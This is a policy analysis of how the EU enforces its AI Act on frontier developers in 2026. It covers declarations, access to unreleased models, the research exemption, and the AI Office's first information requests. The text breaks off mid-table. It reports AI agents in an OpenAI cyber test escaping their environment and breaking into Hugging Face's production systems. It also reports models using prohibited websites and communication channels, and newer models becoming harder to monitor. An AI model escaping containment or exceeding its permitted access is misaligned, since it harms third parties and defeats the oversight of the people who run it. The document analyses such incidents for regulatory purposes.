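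The hope looks exaggerated, at least until the next presidential election. Bertoldi and Buti note that Trump has threatened to veto AI legislation, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A treaty would be harder still, since the president negotiates it and two-thirds of the Senate must consent. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Friendlier Congress, restless president* adds that Europe did not feature in the campaign, and that Trump may become less predictable abroad after a defeat at home. American voters did care about AI, but much of their anger was about data centres, and a senator who won by opposing one may have no opinion on external evaluation.

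Six days after the elections, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of whom joined by video. The meeting produced the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), whose signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of non-sensitive test results. Developers also promised mechanisms to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. If the signatories keep these promises, the public will learn more about test results than the code guarantees.

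The declaration's wording leaves developers plenty of room to avoid its commitments. They have to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable and no sanctions. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety centre CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

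The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories of the declaration. Seven of the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, had already signed the EU code, so the declaration added few developers. Stanciuc reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part but that the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The EU did not sign either. France, Finland and the Netherlands signed individually, but Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) found no official EU representatives on the list of participants. France had not joined the call that von der Leyen signed in September, and it led a declaration in November without the EU. Europeans would probably have more influence in a negotiation with Washington if they had a single initiative to defend.

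EU leaders held what European Council President António Costa called their first in-depth discussion of AI at an informal summit in Dublin that same month, according to Report.az's *Costa* (2026). They agreed to return to the subject in February 2027. At the press conference, von der Leyen spoke mainly about investment, including roughly €30 billion for AI computing centres.

Canada made the most concrete proposal for a permanent body, a "technology stability board" modeled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations to governments. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the board would evaluate models before their release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Von der Leyen offered to work with Canada and others on evaluation and early warnings.

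A board that can only make recommendations could still help the AI Office, though it would not bind American developers. If several governments agreed on how to test a model for dangerous cyber abilities, it would be harder for a company to dismiss the EU's questions as peculiar to Europe. On 3 December, Solomon said the board was urgently needed but did not directly answer when reporters asked whether it would be set up, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

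## Mythos and the Hugging Face intrusion: do the rules reach unreleased models?

A board like the one Canada proposed could evaluate a model before release only if the developer gave it access. EU officials had trouble getting such access in spring 2026, when Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of releasing it to everyone. In July, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during an internal test. Both events came before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. Those powers would have helped only if the AI Act applied to the models involved, and it is uncertain whether the Act covers a model its developer has not put on sale.

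### Who in the EU had access to Mythos

By 11 May 2026 the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times but had not discussed access to its models. OpenAI had meanwhile offered access to a new model. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was too early to speculate about Anthropic, as Landauro reported in *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026).

Anthropic did make an offer to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, apparently after that. Pisonero Hernández mentions it in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, a report on Commissioner Virkkunen's reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament. ENISA supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office, so the office may have learned something about the model through ENISA. But the offer doesn't establish that anyone tested the model, and ENISA cannot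 enforce the AI Act. In late July, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the AI Office and its external evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Mythos.

Müller had asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Virkkunen answered that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds. She added that "requests for information and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory" from August.

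Before August, the AI Office could make requests but had little power to enforce them. By signing the code, Anthropic had promised to provide a Model Report when it placed a model like Mythos on the EU market. Officials who wanted to test the model themselves, however, needed Article 92 of the Act, which they could not use until August.

A model on restricted release can still fall under the Act, because supplying it to a single business customer in the EU can count as placing it on the market. If Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to the security team of one bank in Frankfurt, the Act would probably have applied. If it had chosen only organisations outside the EU, the main duties would not yet have begun, and the August powers might not have helped either. A developer that limits early access to a small group for good safety reasons can therefore postpone European supervision of its most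 capable model as a side effect.

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July, says that the availability of frontier models often depends on "non-transparent, foreign-led processes". By the end of 2026 the Commission wants a blueprint for how developers can give European organisations access to models with advanced cyber abilities. The blueprint should include criteria for choosing the organisations and a plan in case a developer or a foreign government withdraws access. It will not create new duties for developers.

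The blueprint is mainly for people who want to use such a model to defend their own networks, whereas the AI Office needs access to judge how dangerous the model is. The Commission plans to fund an EU capacity for such evaluations in 2027, because most of the leading external evaluators work outside the EU. Developers could use it to meet their duties under the code, but the plan presents it as a European option rather than a requirement.

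Even governments with more experience of testing models depend on the developer's goodwill for access. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company.

### The intrusion of July 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment it had meant to keep closed. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) puts the number of agents at more than 700. Anthropic then reviewed over 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

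Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told The Next Web that "we got lucky this time". She saw the intrusion as a warning about loss of control and cyber offence, two of the four risks the code requires providers to assess.

Accounts differ on how Brussels found out. Brando Benifei, Parliament's lead on the AI Act, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". But Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had told them before going public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Both accounts can be true if the Commission did not tell Parliament. When journalists later asked Regnier about the incidents, he said the Commission took them very seriously but gave no details of its talks with the companies (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

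Virkkunen was less reassuring in November, when she told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She said the Commission lacked an overall picture, partly because companies do not always know what their agents are doing. The AI Office had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions.

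Virkkunen treated reporting as a legal duty. Others thought the companies had no such duty in this case, and that the Commission knew about the intrusion only because the companies had chosen to tell it. If those critics are right, another developer could legally stay silent next time.

### The exemption for research and testing

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market or put into service. The definition of a general-purpose model, which Khutsishvili (2025) quotes in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, contains a similar exception. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) distinguishes the exception for product-oriented research from those for scientific research and open source. A company like OpenAI would rely on the exception for product-oriented research.

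There are good reasons for such an exemption. Developers discard most of their experimental versions, so writing full compliance documents for each would be wasteful. A law meant to encourage companies to look for dangerous abilities should also avoid making that search legally risky.

But developers must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market, according to the European Commission's press release *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law therefore requires developers to run their most dangerous tests at a stage when, because of the exemption, most of its other rules may not apply to them.

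The exemption covers only testing before a model reaches the market, so it does not obviously protect tests of a model already on sale. It also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. It would be a stretch to argue that the July test became a real-world test once the agents were on the internet, because the Act defines real-world testing as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. OpenAI wanted a laboratory test and did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face.

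### When a model's life cycle begins

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run, and every version from that run, released or not, counts as the same model. Virkkunen defended the Act in October by saying that its rules cover the life cycle of models, Arab48 reported. Article 55 partly supports her, since it also covers risks that stem from a model's development.

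The guidelines explain what counts as one model, but they cannot repeal the exemption in Article 2(8). The most natural way to reconcile the two is to read a provider's duties as beginning when the first version reaches the EU market, rather than on the first day of training, and then extending to other versions of the same model, including those still in the laboratory.

At least one duty can apply before a model's release. The two-week deadline for notifying the Commission about a model above the compute threshold can fall in the middle of training. Lawmakers evidently wanted the AI Office to know about such models before launch. The Act's recital on internal use also suggests that the rules can reach unreleased models, because its exception does not cover models with systemic risk. If a company's engineers used an unreleased model for their daily work, the company would find it harder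 to describe that use as research.

### What signatories promised for models in development

The code's signatories promised to do more before a model's release than the Act clearly requires, such as testing it during training and halting development if necessary. Their commitments to report incidents and keep the model secure, which includes preventing it from escaping, apply throughout its life cycle.

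Read literally, these promises covered OpenAI's test in July, regardless of what Article 2(8) exempts. An intrusion into another company's production systems also looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which a signatory must report within five days of learning that its model was involved.

The AI Office would struggle to enforce such a promise, because it can fine a company for breaking the Act but not for breaking the code. OpenAI could also argue that the code only explains how to comply with Article 55, so it can't apply where Article 55 doesn't.

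The code also covers internal use less fully than release. A developer could use a very capable model in-house for a year, perhaps to help build its successor, without having to send the office a Model Report on it. The Action Plan's frontier AI safety measures do not change this, since they concern evaluation before release and access for European users.

### Two readings of the intrusion

Küsters, of the think tank cep, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the intrusion fell outside the Act. In his view, Article 2(8) applied because the model was unreleased and the test was internal, and the duty to report serious incidents binds only providers of models on the market. He concludes that there was no clear channel for reporting the incident to the AI Office. According to Uuk, the New York Times took a similar view in September, calling the breach a murky area for enforcement.

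However, more than one model took part. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* cites OpenAI as saying that the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed internal research prototype. Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* describes Sol as a released product available in Europe, and infers that OpenAI had duties to secure it and to report serious incidents. If Sol was already on the EU market at the time of the test, the exemption for pre-release testing did not apply to it.

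Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reports a different argument from a Commission official, who thought the Act could apply if a model escaped from its test environment and this affected the EU market. The argument would cover even a model that nobody had sold, but the Act's text supports it less clearly. Article 2(8) depends on when a test takes place, regardless of what goes wrong. The Commission would also have to show that an attack on an American company had an effect in Europe.

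What the Act requires therefore depends largely on which model the agents were using:

| Model under test | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Already on the EU market | Covered, including tests after release |
| Unreleased, but from the same pre-training run as a model on the EU market | Covered under the Commission's guidelines, though the provider could contest this |
| Unreleased and from a new pre-training run | Mostly exempt until release, apart from the duty to notify |
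| Released only outside the EU | Duties tied to the EU market have not begun |

Sol seems to belong in the first row. The prototype could belong in the second or the third, and outsiders can't tell which without knowing how OpenAI trained it.

The rule that treats later versions as the same model can also help a developer. If the first version came out early enough for the transitional period to apply, an unreleased successor from the same training run could fall within the Act, but its provider would not have to comply until August 2027. If the training run was newer, OpenAI's duties already applied in July 2026, but the AI Office could not yet enforce them. A court might have to decide whether the office could later fine a company for something that happened in July.

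For incident reporting, the case for applying the Act is stronger than the case against, provided that Sol was on sale in the EU. The code covers incidents in which a signatory's model was even indirectly involved, so it should not matter how much of the work the prototype did. Küsters has the better argument that OpenAI did not owe a full risk assessment of the prototype, if it came from a new pre-training run. He would probably be right about reporting too if OpenAI had tested only such a prototype. That is a serious weakness in the rules, because developers are most likely to find abilities they have not seen before in new models.

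Other laws fill only part of the gap. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) explains that a company breached by an AI agent has the same reporting duties as after any other attack. It is less clear how computer misuse offences apply when there is no human attacker, and who is responsible for what the agent did. Hugging Face therefore had clearer legal duties than the company whose agents attacked it.

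### Proposals to close the gap

Küsters wants the Commission and the AI Office to clarify how developers should report serious incidents during pre-release tests. The clarification could come in the code, in guidance on Article 55 or through a separate mechanism. He compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as those involving certified aircraft.

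Amending the code is probably the quickest of these routes. Companies can promise to report incidents that the law doesn't require them to report, and the AI Office already has to review the code regularly. Guidance could clarify doubtful cases, such as a new version of a model already on sale, but it could not override Article 2(8). A new promise in the code would not bind Meta or the Chinese developers. To bind them, lawmakers would have to amend the Act so that the reporting duty began with a model's training rather than its sale.

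American legislators have proposed a rule of roughly that kind for a different duty. Days after the intrusion, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to The Next Web, it would require developers to be able to slow or shut down any model that cost $100 million or more to train. That threshold does not depend on whether the developer sells the model.

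Virkkunen has focused more on the market. In an October interview reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), she said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That is sensible, but the harm in July came from testing a prototype that was not on the market. The Commission's new whistleblower channel, which McNeil (2026) describes in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, may be more useful here, because an employee could use it to tell the AI Office about an incident the company had not disclosed.

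Uuk reports that some members of the European Parliament want to add liability rules to the Act. If developers had to pay for damage their agents caused during tests, they would have a reason to contain those agents properly, whether or not the AI Office knew about the tests. Such rules would also partly replace the liability directive that the Commission abandoned in 2025.

Before EU leaders discussed AI in November, Finland and Estonia asked in a letter for EU-level measures to respond to serious AI incidents and for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* summarises the letter, which Politico had seen.

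### Hungary's safety teams

Hungary made the most far-reaching proposal in an informal paper in October 2026. It suggested a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who would assess a model's risks while a company was still developing and testing it. The experts could slow or stop the model's development if they considered it dangerous, as 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026) reports. Calea Europeană adds that the experts would have security clearance, and that Hungary wanted a network of national contact points for cases where a developer loses control of a model.

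Zoltán Tanács, the Hungarian technology minister, compared the idea with Amodei's call for outside experts in development and testing, but said that developers' voluntary promises were not enough. The difference would matter most when the experts and the company disagreed, because Hungary's team could overrule the company, while evaluators it had invited could only warn it.

The team would close much of the gap that the intrusion exposed, because officials inside a laboratory would not have to wait for a Model Report or an incident report and would know which model was under test. Security clearance might also make developers less afraid of their secrets leaking.

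The AI Office can restrict or withdraw a model on the EU market, but nothing in the Act clearly lets it halt a training run in California. The EU could require developers to give the team access as a condition of selling in Europe, but that would take new legislation, and a developer might respond by launching in Europe later or not at all. The US government, which had opposed even the draft code, would very likely object to European officials having the power to stop an American company's research.

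Staffing would be hard too. Placing three experts at each of the six US developers that signed the safety chapter would take 18 people, nearly half the number Virkkunen gave for the AI Office's safety unit. They would need to understand each company's systems well enough to tell a dangerous result from an ordinary one, and stay independent of colleagues they worked beside every day.

The contact points would be much easier to set up, since no one would have to enter a laboratory. A national authority could also use them to warn local companies during an attack. But they would depend on developers noticing a loss of control and reporting it quickly, so they would work best alongside a clear duty to report incidents from tests.

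Tanács promoted the proposal again at a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reports that the French minister wanted Europe to help shape AI safety frameworks and that the Estonian minister called for a global understanding of the risks. The German minister said that Europe had to catch up with the leading developers. The article does not report any other minister endorsing the idea of putting EU experts inside the laboratories.

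## The first use of enforcement powers

While ministers discussed new powers for the EU, the AI Office began to use those it had gained on 2 August 2026. Four months later, it had sent model developers two rounds of questions but had taken no further public action.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The AI Office can enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| 24 August | It sends its first requests for information |
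| 9 October | The AI Act's Scientific Panel holds a special meeting on loss of control |
| 6 November | The AI Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic questions about incidents |
| 2 December | The bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material begin |

The office also opened three reporting channels when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). People who work with a provider can report violations confidentially, and so can businesses that build on its model. Anyone can complain about an AI system the office supervises, such as a chatbot. None of these channels seems to suit an independent researcher who suspects that a developer tested a model badly, since that complaint concerns the model rather than a system.

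### The requests of August 2026

Sources disagree about when the first requests went out. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, gives 24 August, while a law firm's note on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that a Commission spokesman confirmed on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. The later date is probably that of Virkkunen's announcement, since the 29th was a Saturday and she wrote about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, according to The Star.

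One set of requests went to developers of the most advanced models and dealt with safety and security. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the 9 October speech in which Virkkunen described the three topics these requests covered. The office asked how companies secure their models, including whether they run them in environments the models cannot break out of. It also asked about external evaluation and how companies monitor the way models are used after release.

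The other set concerned copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, it went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal compliance talks with the AI Office. They had to supply the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright law. Borak and The Star give that figure as the total for all the requests, so it is unclear whether the total was a little over 30 or closer to 40.

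Some of these companies may not have broken the law. A developer whose models were all on the EU market before August 2025 has until August 2027 to publish its summaries. For the others, the breach is easy to establish, because an official can check whether a summary exists without knowing how the model works. The safety answers are much harder to judge. A company may say its test environment is secure and believe it, as OpenAI presumably did before its agents escaped in July.

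Not every provider received a request. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some providers, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Leaving those providers out is a sensible way to reduce a small office's workload, and it gives companies a reason to cooperate early. But the Commission did not name the recipients, so outsiders can't tell whether a company received no request because it had satisfied the officials or only because it was talking to them.

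### Whether the companies had to answer

Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In some areas of EU law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but must answer one that the Commission makes by formal decision. If that applied here, the office's first use of its powers would not have obliged the recipients to answer.

The August requests were simple in form, but the companies very likely had to answer them. Requests about models rest on Article 91, and Mondaq describes these as legally binding. Each must state its legal basis, set a deadline and warn of fines, and a company that ignores one can be fined. Mondaq describes a more lenient rule only for the AI systems that the office supervises. A company that ignores a simple request about a system faces no penalty, although it can be fined for an incorrect or misleading reply.

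Some doubt remains because the letters are not public. In mid-October Hardwareluxx noted that outsiders did not know which form the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic took. Mätzler's later account suggests that they were simple requests too, but he doesn't name the recipients he represents. A company facing a fine might also argue that the word "simple" had misled it. Virkkunen said in November that all the companies had replied, so none has yet had reason to make that argument, at least over the safety requests.

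### The reported investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's tone sharpened in September, after reports that OpenAI's models had used websites and means of communication that the company's own rules prohibited. A spokesman said it was high time for providers to put their affairs in order and get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which draws on a report by Heise.

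On 9 October Virkkunen addressed the special meeting of the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. According to the European Commission, the meeting's subjects were loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor advanced models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, Virkkunen mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta as well as at OpenAI and Anthropic, and at independent organisations that evaluate models.

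Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Citing that report, Constantin writes that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent requests for information. Her outlet had not verified the report.

Other outlets soon repeated that an investigation had begun, and Punto Informatico wrote that Virkkunen had confirmed it in Dublin on 14 October. The passage of her speech that Constantin quotes doesn't support this. In it, she said that the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring, but she named no company. Those are the three topics of the August letters, so much of the October news may have been about requests already seven weeks old. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI e Anthropic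 nel mirino UE* was more careful, noting that the Commission had not officially announced any proceeding.

The office was looking into the two companies' conduct, which one could call an investigation in ordinary speech. But a request for information doesn't mean that officials have found, or even suspect, a breach.

### The questions of November 2026

On Friday 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Virkkunen revealed this the following Monday in Lisbon, where she met four journalists. In Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, she explains that the office wanted to know:

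- how many incidents there had been
- what kinds of incident had occurred in Europe
- which models had caused them
- how the companies had changed their practices afterwards

The office also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk's summary of a Commission spokesperson's remarks. The code relies on monitoring after release, and some of its rules give outside evaluators access to a model's written reasoning. If people can no longer learn much from that reasoning, a company could follow these rules and still miss a dangerous model.

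None of the reports makes clear whether the November questions were a new formal request under Article 91 or a follow-up to the earlier one. The difference would matter if a company gave no answer or an incomplete one.

Three months after enforcement began, Virkkunen admitted that the Commission sometimes learns of incidents from the press. This is awkward because signatories must report serious incidents within 15 days at most. She also made clear that companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic had had incidents.

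The remark doesn't prove that anyone broke the rules. A company may have learned late that its model was involved, the incident may have been too minor to report, or the Act may not yet have applied to the model. But if the answers show that a company knew about a serious incident and didn't report it for a month, the AI Office would have a strong first case, because it could prove the breach from dates alone, without arguing about whether the company's safeguards were good enough.

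According to ECO, Virkkunen also told the journalists that the AI Act requires developers of very capable models to have external experts test them. That requirement comes from the code, not from Article 55, so she may just have been speaking imprecisely. But if the AI Office assesses the answers on the same basis, companies that never signed the code, such as Meta, will in effect have to meet one of its most demanding commitments.

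### Steps the AI Office has not taken

Asked in Lisbon what would come next, Virkkunen said the first actions are always requests for information and that investigations were also possible. She evidently did not think the office had opened one yet. On 16 November the office briefed the AI Act's Advisory Forum, where businesses and civil society are represented, on its enforcement work. Uuk's summary of the meeting mentions no new steps.

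By early December the Commission had not announced any evaluation of a model under Article 92, any order to correct or withdraw a model, or any fine on a model provider. An evaluation could have started in private, but etailment reported in September that the Commission was still building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself. The Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this and would not say which versions of their models it hoped to examine.

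The Commission sent more requests for information on 2 December, when the new bans took effect, but not under the AI Act. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that it used the Digital Services Act to question Google Play, Google Search, Apple's App Store and Meta about "nudification" apps. The choice of law is weak evidence of how willing the Commission is to use the AI Act, because these services spread the apps but don't usually make them, so the law on online platforms fits better.

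### Staff and tasks

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, a Commission official told Soares. The AI safety team had 38 people, and the regulation and compliance team had 34. The Commission had proposed another 38 posts for the new enforcement tasks, but these depend on the EU's budget for 2027.

If about ten companies received the safety requests, as earlier reports suggested, the safety team has fewer than four people for each company. Besides reading the replies, the office has to assess Model Reports and incident reports, advise signatories on what the code means, prepare its own tests and review the code. The Digital Omnibus also gave it sole responsibility for many AI systems, including ChatGPT. Other teams do some of this work, but few of them will have the technical knowledge to tell whether a developer's safety argument is sound.

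The new posts would help, though less than the code's authors wanted. They had recommended 100 people for the safety unit alone. Even if the office gave it every one of the new posts, the unit would have

38 + 38 = 76 people.

In practice it will get fewer, because some staff will have to work on chatbots and complaints. The whole office would grow to 183 people, still below the 200 that Geoffrey Hinton and other signatories asked for in June 2025.

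The Scientific Panel makes up for part of the shortage. Three of its members, Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, helped lead the drafting of the code's safety rules, so they know what the rules were meant to achieve. But most of the panel's experts work in academia, and they can only advise the office on a case, not run it. The office also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, to advise it on matters including model testing.

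Chloé Touzet of SaferAI put the number of people working on enforcement at about 35 and told Soares that they should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Her figure roughly matches the compliance team and seems to leave out the safety team, so it may be too low by half. Her advice would be right either way. The copyright requests probably matter to many rightsholders, but chasing 30 companies for missing summaries could easily take up time the office needs for a handful of frontier developers.

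### Whether enforcement is too slow

Before the Commission's powers began, SaferAI and other organisations were already pressing it to use them. In a July letter, researchers and civil society groups asked Ursula von der Leyen and Virkkunen to use the new tools "with confidence and resolve", and argued that the regime would lose credibility if the Commission never imposed penalties where they were appropriate. Touzet said they wanted to be on record before the first decisions because the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". On her estimate, that period ends between November 2026 and February 2027.

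Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* similarly argued in May that the office's early choices would influence whether companies treat the code as a serious framework or a voluntary gesture. This is plausible, because a company deciding how much to spend on external evaluation will look at what happened to competitors that spent little.

By early autumn, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, thought enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology, according to Uuk, who cites Politico. His criticism is hard to dismiss as routine opposition because he belongs to the same party as von der Leyen. It is also unexpected because he had warned during the negotiations that the Act's deadlines were too short. Uuk also summarises a New York Times article from late September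 that blamed tight budgets, too few staff and fears about competitiveness.

In November The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote to the EU's national leaders, joined by Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper. According to Uuk, they wanted the Commission to follow its requests with the full range of measures, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU should be able to check claims such as how much computation a company used or what its evaluations found.

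The Commission prefers to start with talks. An official told Soares in July that the office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The Commission has defended its caution in more detail under the Digital Services Act, where it faces the same criticism. According to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, it says that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants companies to improve their services more than it wants to punish them. In December 2026 it closed one case against Facebook and Instagram because Meta had promised changes, such as making it easier to report illegal content.

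There are good arguments for this. The office sent its first requests 22 days after it gained its powers, which is quick for a public authority in August. An early fine over the July intrusion would also have been risky, because it is unclear whether the Act covered all the models involved and whether the office can punish conduct from before 2 August. If a court annulled the office's first decision, developers would take the next one less seriously.

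The record under the Digital Services Act gives reason to doubt that dialogue will lead to firm decisions within a reasonable time. The Commission has supervised the largest platforms under that law since April 2023 and has opened more than a dozen cases, some of which have lasted for years. By December 2026 it had fined three companies: Temu, AliExpress and X. Platforms change slowly enough that a decision after three years may still be useful, but a frontier model will probably have had several successors by then.

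It is too early to blame the AI Office for not having fined anyone, but the critics are right to ask for evaluations soon. Dialogue works well for finding out what a company believes about its models, but badly when the company is wrong, as OpenAI and Anthropic both were in believing that their test environments were closed. The office can want to test a model itself without suspecting anyone of lying. It need not wait until its own laboratory is ready, because it already works with external evaluators and has been able to demand access to models since August.

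## Whether the code changed what developers do

The AI Office has not publicly ordered any developer to change a model, so any effect of the code so far must come from companies changing their conduct before they are ordered to. Some have clearly written new safety documents with the code in mind. It is much harder to show that they test or release models differently, because the leading companies already did, or had promised to do, much of what the code requires.

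### What companies had promised before

At least twelve companies had published or announced a frontier safety framework by November 2025, more than half of them that year, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The drafts of the code may have encouraged this, but the promises developers made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 explain it at least as well.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), written for SaferAI, scored twelve of these documents on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

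Several of the criteria are similar to the code's, though they are not the code's own. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. The code's model arrangement for large companies includes both. Most companies also scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks, which the code requires in some form. So the code had plenty of room to change what companies do, especially how they govern risk.

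These scores measure whether a written promise exists, not how good it is. They are also a slightly late baseline, since the study came out four months after the duties began. But the comparison in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists an OpenAI framework from April 2025 and an Anthropic one from May, both older than the final code. Those from xAI and Google DeepMind date from August and September, just after the code.

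### New documents written for regulators

Anthropic and OpenAI now each have two frameworks, an older voluntary one and a newer one for legal compliance. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the EU code.

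Both companies say they were already doing much of what the code asks. Anthropic described much of its new framework as "an evolution of practices we've followed for years". OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before enforcement began, explains how the company's work fits the code. Most of its examples predate the code: testing before release, system cards (public reports on a model's abilities and tests), outside testers, and a Preparedness Framework in place since 2023. Companies have a reason to present their compliance this way whether or not it is accurate, because safety work looks better when it seems voluntary.

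California's law and the code both require a written framework, which makes the code's effect harder to isolate. The most useful evidence therefore comes from requirements that are in the code but not in California's law, and the clearest case is harmful manipulation. In December 2025, Anthropic listed the risks in its compliance framework as cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, its *Transparency Hub* listed manipulation too. The December list may have been incomplete, but Anthropic's voluntary policy still has no threshold for manipulation, so the EU code is the most likely reason the company covers this risk in the framework it wrote for regulators.

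OpenAI's framework shows how small such an addition can be. It has three risk tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It argues that monitoring after release often addresses manipulation better than testing a model beforehand. That may be right for influence campaigns, whose effect depends on who spreads a message and who reads it. But the code requires tiers for all four of its specified risks, and OpenAI does not seem to comply unless the confidential version contains tiers that the public summary leaves out.

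Other parts of the framework also look like effects of the EU rules. The board of OpenAI Ireland, the legal provider of OpenAI's models in the EU, oversees systemic risk. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the Model Reports on its most capable models, and it promises a remediation plan if it finds that it has departed from the code. These measures change OpenAI's procedures, although the framework does not state that the Irish board can stop a release.

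A company with two frameworks can also weaken the voluntary one without changing the other. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits. Some made a pause depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary system as starting to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

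This makes the code more valuable, because its rule against proceeding with an unacceptable risk applies whatever competitors do. But a company that becomes more tolerant of risk can revise both documents.

### Scores of signatories and non-signatories

The institute's index is the broadest independent comparison of developers. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, mostly from public documents. They also surveyed the nine companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

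| Company | Signed the code? | Overall grade | Previous grade (winter 2025) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
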